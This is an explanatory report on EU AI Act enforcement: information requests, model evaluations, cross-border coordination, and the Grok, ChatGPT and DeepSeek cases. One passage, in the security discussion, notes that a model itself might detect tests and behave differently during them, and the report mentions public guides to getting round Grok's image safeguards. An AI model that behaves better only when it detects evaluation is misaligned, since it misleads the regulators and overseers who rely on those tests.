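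Two large American companies have at least replied to the requests within weeks, without a fine or a court case. Neither had much reason to refuse, since both had already described the incidents in public. A request for embarrassing information known only inside the company would be a harder test.

### Testing the model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk at EU level. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Commission then adopts a decision that sets out what access the developer must give, by what technical means and by when.

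The simplest form of access is an API, which shows evaluators how the model behaves but not why. The procedural regulation also allows the Commission to demand:

- the source code
- the weights
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs
- any level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The last item is especially useful because laboratories often have versions of a model without the safeguards that customers encounter. An evaluator who sees only the public version may learn that it refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not how capable it would be if someone removed the safeguards. The decision can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't grant access in name only through a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

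Evaluators can do all of this from Brussels while the model stays on a server in California. They can begin work on an open-weight model without the developer's help, but they would still have to ask it for its training data and internal test results.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and adjust the model to do well on them. But developers also use logs to spot intruders, and someone who stole an evaluator's password could work unobserved while logging is off. The regulation lets the Commission require the switch-off only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require.

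### Data, code and inspections for AI systems

Article 74(12) gives national authorities access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the data its provider used to train, validate and test it. They can ask for whatever they need for their tasks, and the provider can give them access remotely.

Access to source code is harder to obtain. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request. It must also need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and must already have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

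An authority may learn little from the code of a system built on a large model. The recruitment tool's code might consist of a few pages of instructions and a connection to the laboratory's server, while the model's weights largely determine how the tool ranks people. Article 74(13) does not mention weights. The procedural regulation for models lists them separately from source code, which suggests that a national authority cannot obtain weights by asking for code.

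An authority can gather some evidence without the provider's help. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets it buy samples of a product under a false identity and take them apart, and Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets it do so remotely. An inspector in Madrid could open an account with a recruitment service under an invented company name and submit made-up applications. The provider would not know it was dealing with an inspector, so it could not prepare a better version for the test.

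The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises. Article 75a also lets it order explanations of how a system works and order a company to preserve data and documents. A preservation order may matter most early in a case, before the company routinely deletes its logs. The order also covers records on foreign servers, although the AI Office may not find out if the company deletes them anyway.

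The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises in the EU. If the laboratory has an office in Dublin, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority beforehand and must apply to an Irish judge if Irish law requires a warrant. The judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file.

No such procedure exists for an office in San Francisco. Under international law, one state's officials may not carry out a search in another state without its consent, and the AI Act cannot change this. Inspectors in Dublin could ask local staff to open files stored in California, but the Act does not settle whether the staff would have to comply.

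Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to enter premises, so even a model developer with an office in Dublin does not face a search under the rules for models. But the AI Office might come across documents about the model while inspecting the same company's chatbot. Article 75a limits the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which seems to allow its use in a case about the model. The company could object that the chatbot inspection was a pretext.

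The rules on interviews are also unclear. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. But the articles on models do not mention interviews, so an engineer in California could probably decline.

### The recruitment tool and the missing model information

In the recruitment example, the laboratory's update has cut the shortlisting rate for applicants with North African names from 20% to 10%, and the Spanish employer alerts the Spanish authority on day 41.

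The authority can start by testing the tool itself. It opens an account and submits 1,000 invented applications, each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's name. If the tool behaves as in the example, it shortlists about 200 of the applications with Spanish names and 100 of those with North African names. A fair tool would almost never produce a gap that large by chance, so the authority has strong evidence of discrimination before requesting any documents.

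It then asks the Dutch company for its documentation, test data and logs. These show that the company's own software had not changed and that the gap appeared on the day of the laboratory's update. The authority wants to know what the laboratory changed, whether it tested the new version for bias and whether the old version still exists. The Dutch company does not know, and the laboratory's representative in Dublin replies that the details are trade secrets.

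Under Article 75(3), a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, once it has made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant without delay, and within 30 days at most. If the Spanish authority writes on day 90, it should have an answer by day 120.

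The AI Office decides what is relevant, so the Spanish authority cannot insist on seeing the laboratory's full test results. The 30-day limit applies even if the AI Office does not yet have the information. In that case, it has to send the laboratory a request under Article 91, wait for the reply and select what to pass on. If the laboratory answered late, the AI Office would probably be late too, and Article 75(3) does not provide for what happens then.

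The laboratory could also object that Article 91 is for checking the laboratory's own compliance, not the Dutch company's. But Article 75(3) says that access to the information "shall be enforced". That would mean little if the AI Office could pass on only what it already had. The Spanish authority can also ask the Commission under Article 88 to use its powers over the laboratory.

The AI Office might sometimes question whether a national authority needs the information. The test with invented names shows that the tool discriminates, and the Spanish authority can require the Dutch company to correct it without knowing exactly what went wrong inside the model. The laboratory's information matters more for choosing a lasting repair and finding other products with the same fault.

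If the Dutch company had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model instead, it could give the authority copies of the old and new versions. The authority could run the same applications through both and confirm that the new version caused the gap. It might still need training records from China to learn why the new version treats the names differently.

### Secrets, security and foreign law

A developer that does not want to hand over information will probably cite trade secrets first. The Act protects secrets mainly by restricting what authorities do with them. Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against intruders and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article does not give a developer a right to refuse because the information is valuable. The developer can still argue that a request is too broad, and may win if the authority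 cannot say why it needs a particular file.

The security objection is more serious, because a frontier model's weights are worth stealing and every copy gives a thief another target. In April 2026, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called for the draft procedural regulation to better protect models' integrity and security and to strengthen rights of defence. Its members have an interest in the matter, since they could be asked for their weights, but a leak from a regulator's computer would harm others besides the developer. The final regulation still lets the Commission request weights, and requires it to check outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them.

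Evaluators can avoid making copies by working on the developer's own servers, but the developer then controls the test conditions. It could connect them to a version that behaves better than the one its customers use, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The AI Office can guard against this by sending the same questions through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers. It would need many questions, because a model's answers vary even when the model has not changed. The comparison would not help if the model itself could detect tests and behave differently during them.

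Foreign law may prevent a willing developer from cooperating. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act make no exception for such laws, so a Chinese laboratory might have to choose which law to break. It could also use the Chinese law as an excuse, and the Commission would struggle to tell whether the laboratory had really sought approval.

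Even full access is of little use without people who can interpret the evidence. The AI Office has only a small safety unit, and Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models even smaller. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and has made Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, its lead scientific adviser. But when it judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any model developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it may count against the people who know frontier models best, because many of them learned about the models by working with the laboratories.

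### What a refusal shows

The Commission can fine a developer for not answering without proving anything about its model, and the lack of an answer can justify an evaluation under Article 92. But silence does not prove that the model is unsafe, and Articles 91 to 94 do not let the Commission presume a breach from it.

How much an authority can infer depends on what the company withholds. A company may have good reasons not to answer a broad question about its future plans, but it has no obvious reason to withhold technical documentation that the Act requires it to keep. Failure to produce that documentation therefore suggests that it is incomplete or does not exist. For high-risk systems, not having the documentation available is itself formal non-compliance under Article 83, as is not having a representative.

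A company may also refuse to incriminate itself. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents but could not compel a company to admit an infringement. The same limit probably applies to the AI Office. It can ask OpenAI for its security alerts from May and June, but probably cannot require the company to state that it assessed the risks inadequately.

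### Which answers outsiders can check

An authority also has to decide whether to believe the answers it receives. It can check some of them without the developer's help:

| Question | How to check from outside | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer published a summary of its training data? | Look for it | Whether the summary is accurate |
| How does the released model behave? | Test it through a customer account | Versions without safeguards, and unreleased models |
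| What access do outside evaluators get? | Ask the evaluators | Anything they have agreed to keep confidential |
| How many incidents were there? | Ask victims and search public reports | Incidents that harmed nobody outside the company |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Look for known break-ins | Most of the laboratory's defences |

Authorities can also partly check how much computing power was used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Suppose the Chinese laboratory publishes a model with 70 billion parameters and says it used 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. With 24 trillion tokens, it would be just above the threshold.

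Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens is in the laboratory's records. The AI Office could check the declared figure against the laboratory's research papers, its computing bills or a former employee's account. If the developer keeps a model's weights secret, outsiders usually cannot confirm the number of parameters either.

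## Coordinating action between national authorities and Brussels

A Spanish authority with good evidence of discrimination can order the Dutch company to fix its recruitment tool, but it can ban the tool only in Spain. If employers in Portugal and France use the same tool, the authorities there have to act as well. The AI Act is designed to make one country's finding take effect across the EU, mainly through notifications and time limits.

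### One case from Madrid to Brussels

The Article 79 procedure begins when an authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The timeline below follows the recruitment example, with 4 April 2028 as the date of the model update, and uses the time limits in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act.

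| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2028 | The laboratory updates its model, and the tool begins to discriminate | – |
| 15 May | The employer alerts the Spanish authority | Immediately after identifying the incident |
| 3 July | The authority asks the AI Office for information about the model | 30 days for the reply |
| 4 September | The authority finishes its evaluation and orders the Dutch company to correct the tool | None for the evaluation |
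| 25 September | The company's time to correct the tool runs out | At most 15 working days |
| 5 October | Spain provisionally bans the tool and notifies the Commission and the other member states | "Without undue delay" |
| 5 January 2029 | Last day for the Commission or another authority to object | Three months from receiving the notification |
| 5 April 2029 | If another authority has objected, the Commission must decide | Six months from the notification |

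In this example, the Commission decides a year and a day after the update. About half of that time passes before the Spanish ban, mostly in discovery and evaluation, for which the Act sets few firm deadlines. An authority with strong test results could move faster by ordering a correction before the AI Office replies. It must still give the company at least ten working days to comment before imposing a measure, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

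Other countries can act before April 2029. If the Spanish authority thinks the problem extends beyond Spain, it must tell the Commission and the other member states about its findings when it orders the correction. The Portuguese authority could then start its own tests in September. The Dutch company must also correct the tool everywhere it has sold it in the EU, so if it obeys the Spanish order, it will also fix the tool for applicants in Lisbon without any other authority having to act.

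If a company does not obey and nobody objects to the Spanish ban within three months, the law deems the ban justified, and the other authorities must take suitable measures in their own markets. In the meantime, the general Market Surveillance Regulation requires them to presume that a product is non-compliant once one authority has found it so, unless their own investigation shows otherwise.

The Dutch authority might object. Suppose it runs the same kind of test with applications in Dutch and finds no gap, because the updated model treats Dutch text differently. The Commission then consults the Spanish authority and the company, evaluates the ban and decides under Article 81 whether it is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the tool; otherwise, Spain must lift the ban. The Commission can also start this procedure without an objection if it considers a ban contrary to EU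 law.

The six months run from Spain's notification, not from the objection, so an objection on the last day leaves the Commission only three months. Article 81 does not provide for a missed deadline. Presumably the ban would stay in force in Spain while the tool remained on sale elsewhere.

The AI Omnibus did not change these periods, including the much shorter ones for prohibited practices. If the tool also inferred the emotions of people at work, other authorities would have 30 days to object, and the Commission would have to decide within 60 days of the notification. For a Spanish ban notified on 5 October 2028, the Commission would have to decide by 4 December, four months earlier than in the discrimination case. These shorter periods are the ones that matter today, because authorities can already enforce the prohibitions.

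A high-risk system can also meet every requirement of the Act and still be dangerous. Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to such a system. The Commission must then review the measure, but it has no fixed deadline for doing so.

### Help from another country's authority

The Spanish authority has no power to enter the Dutch company's office, but it can ask the Dutch authority for help under the Market Surveillance Regulation. It can request information that only the Dutch authority can compel somebody to provide, and the Dutch authority must answer within 30 days. It can also request enforcement measures in the Netherlands, which the Dutch authority must take without delay. The Dutch authority may refuse either request if the Spanish authority has not justified it well enough, or if helping would seriously disrupt its own work, a ground that an authority with two AI specialists might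 well use.

This system is less useful when the developer is outside the EU. Suppose a Canadian company sells the recruitment tool and has a representative in Dublin. No authority in the EU has the company's engineers or servers on its territory. The Irish authority can visit the representative and copy the declaration and technical documentation, but the Spanish authority could have requested those by letter. Irish help is most useful when the representative ignores the letter. Countries where many foreign companies appoint representatives may also receive far more requests than others, and the Act gives them no extra money to handle them.

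Under Article 74(11), national authorities and the Commission may also propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states. The AI Office helps coordinate these investigations. If a faulty update to one model affected both a Spanish recruitment service and a Polish credit-scoring tool, for example, one team could test both products, and each authority could use the results.

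However, the article only allows authorities to propose a joint investigation, and nobody has to join. It also does not provide for a joint decision, so each authority still has to issue its own order afterwards. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, authorities cannot yet use it for recruitment tools. They could still work together informally on a prohibited practice.

### When the AI Office has the case

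If the American laboratory sold its own recruitment tool, built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory. The Spanish authority could not use Article 79 against it, but could ask the AI Office to act under Article 75(2a). In its request, the authority would have to name the laboratory, describe the facts, identify the provisions it thinks the laboratory broke and explain any harm. If the authority sent the request on 3 July 2028, the AI Office would have to reply by 3 November.

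That reply states only whether the AI Office intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it does use them, it must report major developments and the outcome, without confidential details. It must take "utmost account" of the request, so it must give serious reasons for refusing but does not have to agree. In the main timeline, Spain had already banned the Dutch company's tool by October, so a national authority may take longer to deal with a laboratory than with a small European firm.

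A request under Article 75(2a) must go through the country's single point of contact, and many member states were late in naming one. Under a looser provision, Article 75a(2), an authority with "reason to suspect" a breach may ask the AI Office to assess the matter. This provision mentions neither a contact point nor a deadline for a reply. An authority that wants an answer should use Article 75(2a) if its government has named a contact point.

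A different procedure applies to chatbots from a company that did not make the underlying model. If people can use the chatbot directly for a high-risk purpose and a national authority has sufficient reason to think it breaks the rules, the authority must work with the AI Office to evaluate it and must inform the AI Board and the other authorities. The national authority remains in charge of the case and can consult AI Office staff who already know the model.

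Article 75(1b) requires national authorities, in turn, to give the AI Office the assistance it needs, including with inspections. If the AI Office asks, an authority may search premises or gather other evidence in its own country on the Office's behalf, following national law. Irish inspectors could therefore visit a laboratory's Dublin subsidiary, so that a small team in Brussels would not have to travel or learn Irish procedure. If a case involves a public body's data or AI system, the national authority must assist.

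Before the AI Office restricts or withdraws a system on a national market, it has to notify the authority for that market. The Act sets no minimum period of notice and gives the authority no veto. The notice would still be useful if, for example, hospitals or schools depended on the system and needed time to replace it. The AI Office's own decisions do not go through the objection procedure in Article 81, so a national authority that disagrees can only try to persuade the AI Office.

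### What the AI Board can decide

The European Commission calls the European Artificial Intelligence Board a "key advisory body" that helps countries apply the Act consistently. The Board discusses guidelines and draft rules, shares expertise, and runs sub-groups where national authorities cooperate. One sub-group brings together the market surveillance authorities and serves as their administrative cooperation group, a type of committee that exists under EU law for many kinds of product. Its members can agree on a common test method or choose a type of system to examine together.

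Neither the Board nor the sub-group can decide that a product breaks the law, order an authority to open a case or settle an objection to a national ban. The data-protection authorities' board can overrule a lead authority, as it did in the Meta case. Under the AI Act, the Commission makes the equivalent decision, so it both supervises the largest laboratories and resolves disputes between national authorities about other developers.

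The Board's recent meetings fit this advisory role. On 17 September 2026, members discussed the Commission's enforcement work, recent AI incidents and cooperation in market surveillance, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). They also considered a plan to second staff from national authorities to the European Data Protection Supervisor. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* reports that on 18 November, member states described their experience with setting up market surveillance and dealing with prohibited practices. Neither account mentions a decision about a particular company or product.

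The November meeting changed how the Board is run. Members will now elect a chair for two years. Previously, the chair rotated among member states. Cyprus presided at the June meeting (Digital Watch, *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*) and Ireland in September, so the leadership changed just as enforcement began. The reform took a long time. Bertuzzi (2025) had already reported in November 2025, in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, that governments could not agree on it.

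The Board also meets too rarely to steer individual cases. It held four meetings in 2026 and expects the next in early March 2027. If a country had notified a ban the day after the November meeting, the three-month period for objections would have ended before the Board met again, as would the Commission's 60-day period for a prohibited practice. Any coordination during a case has to happen in the sub-group or through direct contact between officials.

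### What ordinary product control shows about sellers abroad

Authorities have cooperated in this way on physical goods for much longer, but sellers outside the EU remain a weak point. In 2017, the Commission reported that 32% of the toys and 58% of the electronic goods that authorities inspected broke EU rules on safety or consumer information. Inspectors look for suspicious products, so the share among all goods on sale was probably lower. The Commission blamed fragmented organisation, scarce resources, poor information, and tools that did little to deter online sellers and those outside the EU. The Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 was its response to these problems.

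Tests of goods bought online gave worse results. In 2020, consumer groups from several countries bought 250 products from online marketplaces, including smoke alarms, toys and chargers, and 66% failed safety tests. In 2024, Toy Industries of Europe, a manufacturers' association, tested about 100 toys from third-party sellers on such marketplaces, and around 80% failed. The association's members compete with those sellers, and in both studies the testers chose products they had reason to suspect. Even so, the later result is no evidence that the new regulation had solved the problem. About 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024, most of them from China, so inspectors can open only a tiny fraction.

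An authority can share a warning about a dangerous charger with every other member state within days, but the seller can list the same charger under a new name, and the authorities have to start over. The makers of small apps that undress people in photographs can do the same, but a large AI laboratory cannot, because its customers know its name and a frontier model costs too much to abandon. The product figures are therefore a better guide to how the Act will work against those apps than against OpenAI or Google.

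The Commission must evaluate the 2019 regulation by the end of 2026, and its work programme for that year included a European Product Act to revise the EU's general product rules. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports that some experts want a single agency to enforce the EU's digital laws. Such an agency could combine teams that now handle the same company separately, but national governments would have to give up some of the control they fought to keep in the AI Omnibus.

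### Grok and several laws at once

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has been the largest test so far of several authorities acting on one AI product. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X, which belongs to the same group, could ask Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), this produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

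| Date in 2026 | Authority | Law | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Italian data-protection authority | Data protection | Warns that such images may break the law |
| January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Online safety | Opens an investigation into X |
| January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opens a formal investigation into X |
| February | UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection | Opens an investigation |
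| 17 February | Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Opens an inquiry into X |
| 2 December | AI Office | AI Act | A new ban on such systems begins to apply |

Among these European authorities, Italy's acted first. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that it had adopted a decision on deepfakes in December 2025, so it had a legal position ready when the images spread. Its warning did not settle the case, because Ireland's authority is the lead authority for X under the GDPR and opened its inquiry almost six weeks later. Outside Europe, Indonesia and Malaysia went further and temporarily blocked Grok in January.

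Also in January, xAI announced technical limits on image generation, the first change to the product. No European authority had finished an investigation by then, so public anger and the threat of penalties probably influenced the company more than any formal order. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) notes that Ofcom, for instance, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

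Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing an investigation by the magazine Wired, reports that despite the limits, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok's own website in June, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were public. It adds that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in documents for its stock market listing. The company evidently took the investigations seriously as a financial risk, even though its safeguards were still incomplete.

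The official cases have moved slowly. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation in mid-October, and Vergnolle was still treating the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December, more than ten months after it opened. In an earlier case, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, for breaches unrelated to the undressing scandal. According to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026), the Commission accepted X's plan to fix those breaches only in July 2026. If the Grok case also took two years, a decision would come in early 2028.

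A dispute about scope may explain part of the delay. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its own service and related systems, but Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave an integrated chatbot out of their reports.

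AI law was written for such products, but it came last. In January, the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and the Act did not specifically ban systems that undress people. The new ban covers systems built for that purpose. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also covers systems where such output is foreseeable and users can reproduce it because the provider lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. This second category could include a general chatbot like Grok.

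The AI Office is responsible for Grok on X and on Grok's own website, because one corporate group develops the model and runs both services. But the ban did not yet apply in January, so the images from that month cannot breach it. The AI Office would need evidence of what Grok does now, perhaps from tests using images of invented people. Colleagues working on the platform case may already hold useful documents about the safeguards, but they would need the company's consent to share them for this purpose.

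Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best response when the Commission had yet to enforce existing rules. The ban does fill a gap, since the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act apply only to very large services and would not cover a small undressing app. But her doubt is hard to dismiss for Grok itself, because X already had a duty to assess and reduce its risks before the scandal began. Another law will not help much if the Commission takes years to apply the Digital Services Act.

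### Duplicate requests, conflicting findings and waiting

The Grok inquiries overlap considerably. The Commission wants to know whether X assessed the risks before launching the image tool. The Irish authority is examining whether X carried out a data-protection impact assessment, which should cover many of the same facts, and the British regulators are asking related questions. A company can spend months answering similar requests and may give slightly different answers that nobody compares.

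The AI Act reduces some of this duplication. When the AI Office requests information about a system, it sends a copy to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based. Under the AI Omnibus, equality bodies and similar organisations now obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which requests any missing material from the company. But the Spanish, Portuguese and French authorities can still each ask the Dutch company for the same test data. The Spanish authority also does not see the AI Office's request when the copy goes only to the Irish authority.

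Conflicting findings are harder to resolve, because Article 81 covers only objections to a measure. If Spain bans the recruitment tool and the Dutch authority disagrees, the Commission decides. If the Dutch authority examines the tool first, finds nothing wrong and closes its file, Spain has no measure to object to. It would have to build its own case and ban the tool itself to get a ruling from the Commission. National authorities can also respond differently to the same foreign product without any formal conflict, as data-protection authorities did in 2025 with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

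The most common failure may be that authorities wait for each other to act, which also leaves the least evidence. The Spanish authority may expect the Dutch one to act because the company is in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority may have received no complaints because the rejected applicants live in Spain. Both may hope that the AI Office will find the fault in the model. Each position is reasonable, and Article 79 sets no deadline for any of them to begin an evaluation.

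The Canadian company has only a representative in Dublin, so it is not even clear which authority the others should wait for. The sub-group of market surveillance authorities could agree that the first authority to receive a well-supported complaint takes the lead and tells the others within a week. This would need no change in the law, but it would rely on overstretched authorities volunteering for cases that benefit people in other countries.

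## Ordering a correction, restriction or withdrawal

Once an authority has found a fault, it must choose a measure. The mildest is a promise that the company drafts itself, and the strongest is removing the product from the whole EU market. Someone who controls the software has to carry out nearly all of these measures. For a foreign product, that may be the developer, an app store or a cloud host, and sometimes nobody can do it.

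### Binding commitments

If the AI Office is investigating a company's chatbot, the company can offer commitments, such as a stricter age check by a certain date. Under Article 75b in Osborne Clarke's text, the AI Office may make them binding and close the case. It publishes the decision and can reopen the case if the facts change, or if the company breaks a commitment or supplied incomplete or misleading information. A company that breaks a binding commitment risks a fine and daily penalty payments.

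For models, Article 93(3) covers only commitments to reduce a systemic risk at EU level, so the Commission could not use it to bind a provider to a promise about copyright. Article 101 allows a fine when a provider ignores a measure that the Commission requested, but does not mention broken commitments. A provider that broke a commitment could therefore argue that the Commission had never requested a measure. The Commission could respond by fining it for the underlying breach or by formally requesting the promised measure.

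Commitments suit cases against developers abroad because the company has agreed to the change and knows how to make it. They might also avoid a dispute about scope. For example, OpenAI could promise to isolate its tests better without conceding that the Act covers an unreleased prototype.

A company may offer an easy change that leaves the fault in place. When Grok's undressing images caused an outcry in January 2026, X limited the image tool to paying subscribers. According to Agence Europe's *X’s restricting Grok AI to paying users “doesn’t change” fundamental issue*, the Commission replied that it did not want users to be able to generate illegal content at all.

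### Orders to correct a fault

If the company offers nothing adequate, the AI Office can find that the chatbot breaks the Act and order changes under Article 75c. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company then has a reasonable period to comply and must describe what it has done.

The European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation also gives national authorities some milder options, including a warning to users and conditions that the company must meet before it continues to sell the product. An authority may use these only if the product is dangerous in certain conditions or for certain people. A companion chatbot that harms children but not adults might qualify, and the authority could require an age check. A warning would not be enough for a recruitment tool that discriminates whenever anyone uses it.

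For models, Article 93 speaks of "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission can request:

- steps to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation, a copyright policy and a representative
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Read literally, the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate a model before demanding a better safeguard, but not before demanding the model's removal. A court would probably not accept removal if a safeguard would have been enough, so the Commission will want an evaluation in either case. As with a national ban, the developer has a right to comment first.

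A laboratory can correct a model it hosts by adding a filter, which may take days, or by retraining the model, which usually takes longer. Users of the laboratory's chatbot get the change immediately. Business customers may not, because many laboratories let them stay on a fixed older version so that their products behave predictably. An order must therefore specify which versions it covers and when the laboratory must retire the faulty ones.

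### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Article 93 applies the same words to models without defining them, so the Commission would have to spell out what the developer must do. The practical meaning depends on how people obtain the model:

| Form | Withdrawal (no new supply) | Recall (existing users lose it) | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
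| Hosted model | Refuse new customers in the EU | Close existing EU accounts | The developer, or a cloud company that resells access |
| Phone app | Remove the app from EU app stores | Stop the server from answering EU users | The app store for withdrawal; the developer for recall |
| Model inside other companies' products | Stop supplying companies that sell in the EU | Each company replaces the model or switches off its product | The developer and every downstream provider |
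| Downloaded open-weight model | Delete the files from public repositories | Every holder deletes its copy | The developer and repositories for withdrawal; nobody can enforce a full recall |

A restriction can also be partial. The Commission could let a laboratory keep its chatbot on the market but require it to disable a feature, such as the ability to run code.

No restriction or withdrawal of a model under the AI Act was public by early December 2026. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, however, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, and considers one unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

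A US order in June 2026 showed how quickly a laboratory can withdraw a hosted model. The government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic could not practically sort the users of a shared service by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

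An EU order would be easier to target because it would depend on users' location. Developers can estimate this from billing addresses, IP addresses and the country of an app-store account, although none of these is perfect.

### App stores, hosts and network operators

If a developer ignores an order, an authority may act through the companies that connect the developer with its users. The Market Surveillance Regulation allows this only when no other effective means would eliminate a serious risk. The authority can first require that content about the product be removed from a website or app, or that a clear warning be displayed there. If nobody complies, it can require online service providers to restrict access to that website or app. Member states may require the authority to go through a court.

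These powers suit the small undressing apps that the AI Act now prohibits. A developer with no office or assets in Europe can ignore letters from a Spanish authority, but Apple and Google have a lot to lose there. App stores also remove apps without an official order. In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, from its store worldwide. *Apple entfernt den KI-Chatbot Talkie weltweit aus dem App Store* (Seyfferth, 2026) links the removal to findings by ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism about AI characters and children.

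Removing an app from a store stops new installations, but copies already on people's phones usually keep working as long as the server responds. Users can also switch to another store. When Apple removed the social network VKontakte and the messenger Max in June 2026, the Russian government advised people to use Android instead, according to WinFuture's *Apple sperrt russische Apps* (2026).

Network operators can block the address of a chatbot's website for everyone in a country. This works less well for a model built into other products. If a Canadian company's app runs on servers in Toronto, those servers contact the laboratory directly, and the request never passes through a European network. If Spanish network operators blocked the laboratory's address, the app would still work in Spain.

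The powers over intermediaries also cover only AI systems. Article 93 is addressed to model providers, so the Commission cannot use it to make a repository delete weights or a cloud host stop running them. It might use platform law instead. In Ireland, for example, the media regulator can ask the High Court to make internet providers block an online platform or host while a breach continues, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. Blocking a whole repository because of one model would be hard to justify, since the site also holds many thousands of harmless ones.

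### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

The best-known European measure against a foreign AI product rested on data-protection law. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about the processing, had no clear legal basis for training on their data, and did not check users' ages. It also noted that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so the Italian authority did not have to wait for a lead authority in another EU country.

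OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. In April, the authority listed the changes it wanted before it would lift the order, with most due by the end of the month. OpenAI published clearer information, gave people a form to object to the use of their data for training, and asked users to confirm their age. It restored access on 28 April, four weeks after the block.

The order worked quickly because OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian customers and could meet most of the demands with new forms and notices. The model could still make false statements about people, which OpenAI said it could not technically correct. The company offered to delete the data instead. The age check initially relied on users telling the truth. The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI in December 2024.

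### The measures against DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek attracted millions of users with its chatbot in January 2025, and data-protection authorities soon asked what happened to their data. Three countries took different approaches:

| Country | What the authority did | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ordered DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data | The app had left Italian app stores a day earlier; people could still reach the website |
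| South Korea | Recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed its data practices | DeepSeek stopped new downloads on 15 February; they resumed on 28 April after changes |
| Germany | The Berlin authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June | The app apparently remained available |

DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority found this unsatisfactory and issued its order, but had no easy way to close a website run from China. A year later, DeepSeek gave Italy's competition authority binding commitments to warn users more clearly about invented answers. This suggests that a developer that rejects one authority's jurisdiction may still negotiate with another, though DeepSeek may simply have found a warning easier to accept than a challenge to how it handled data.

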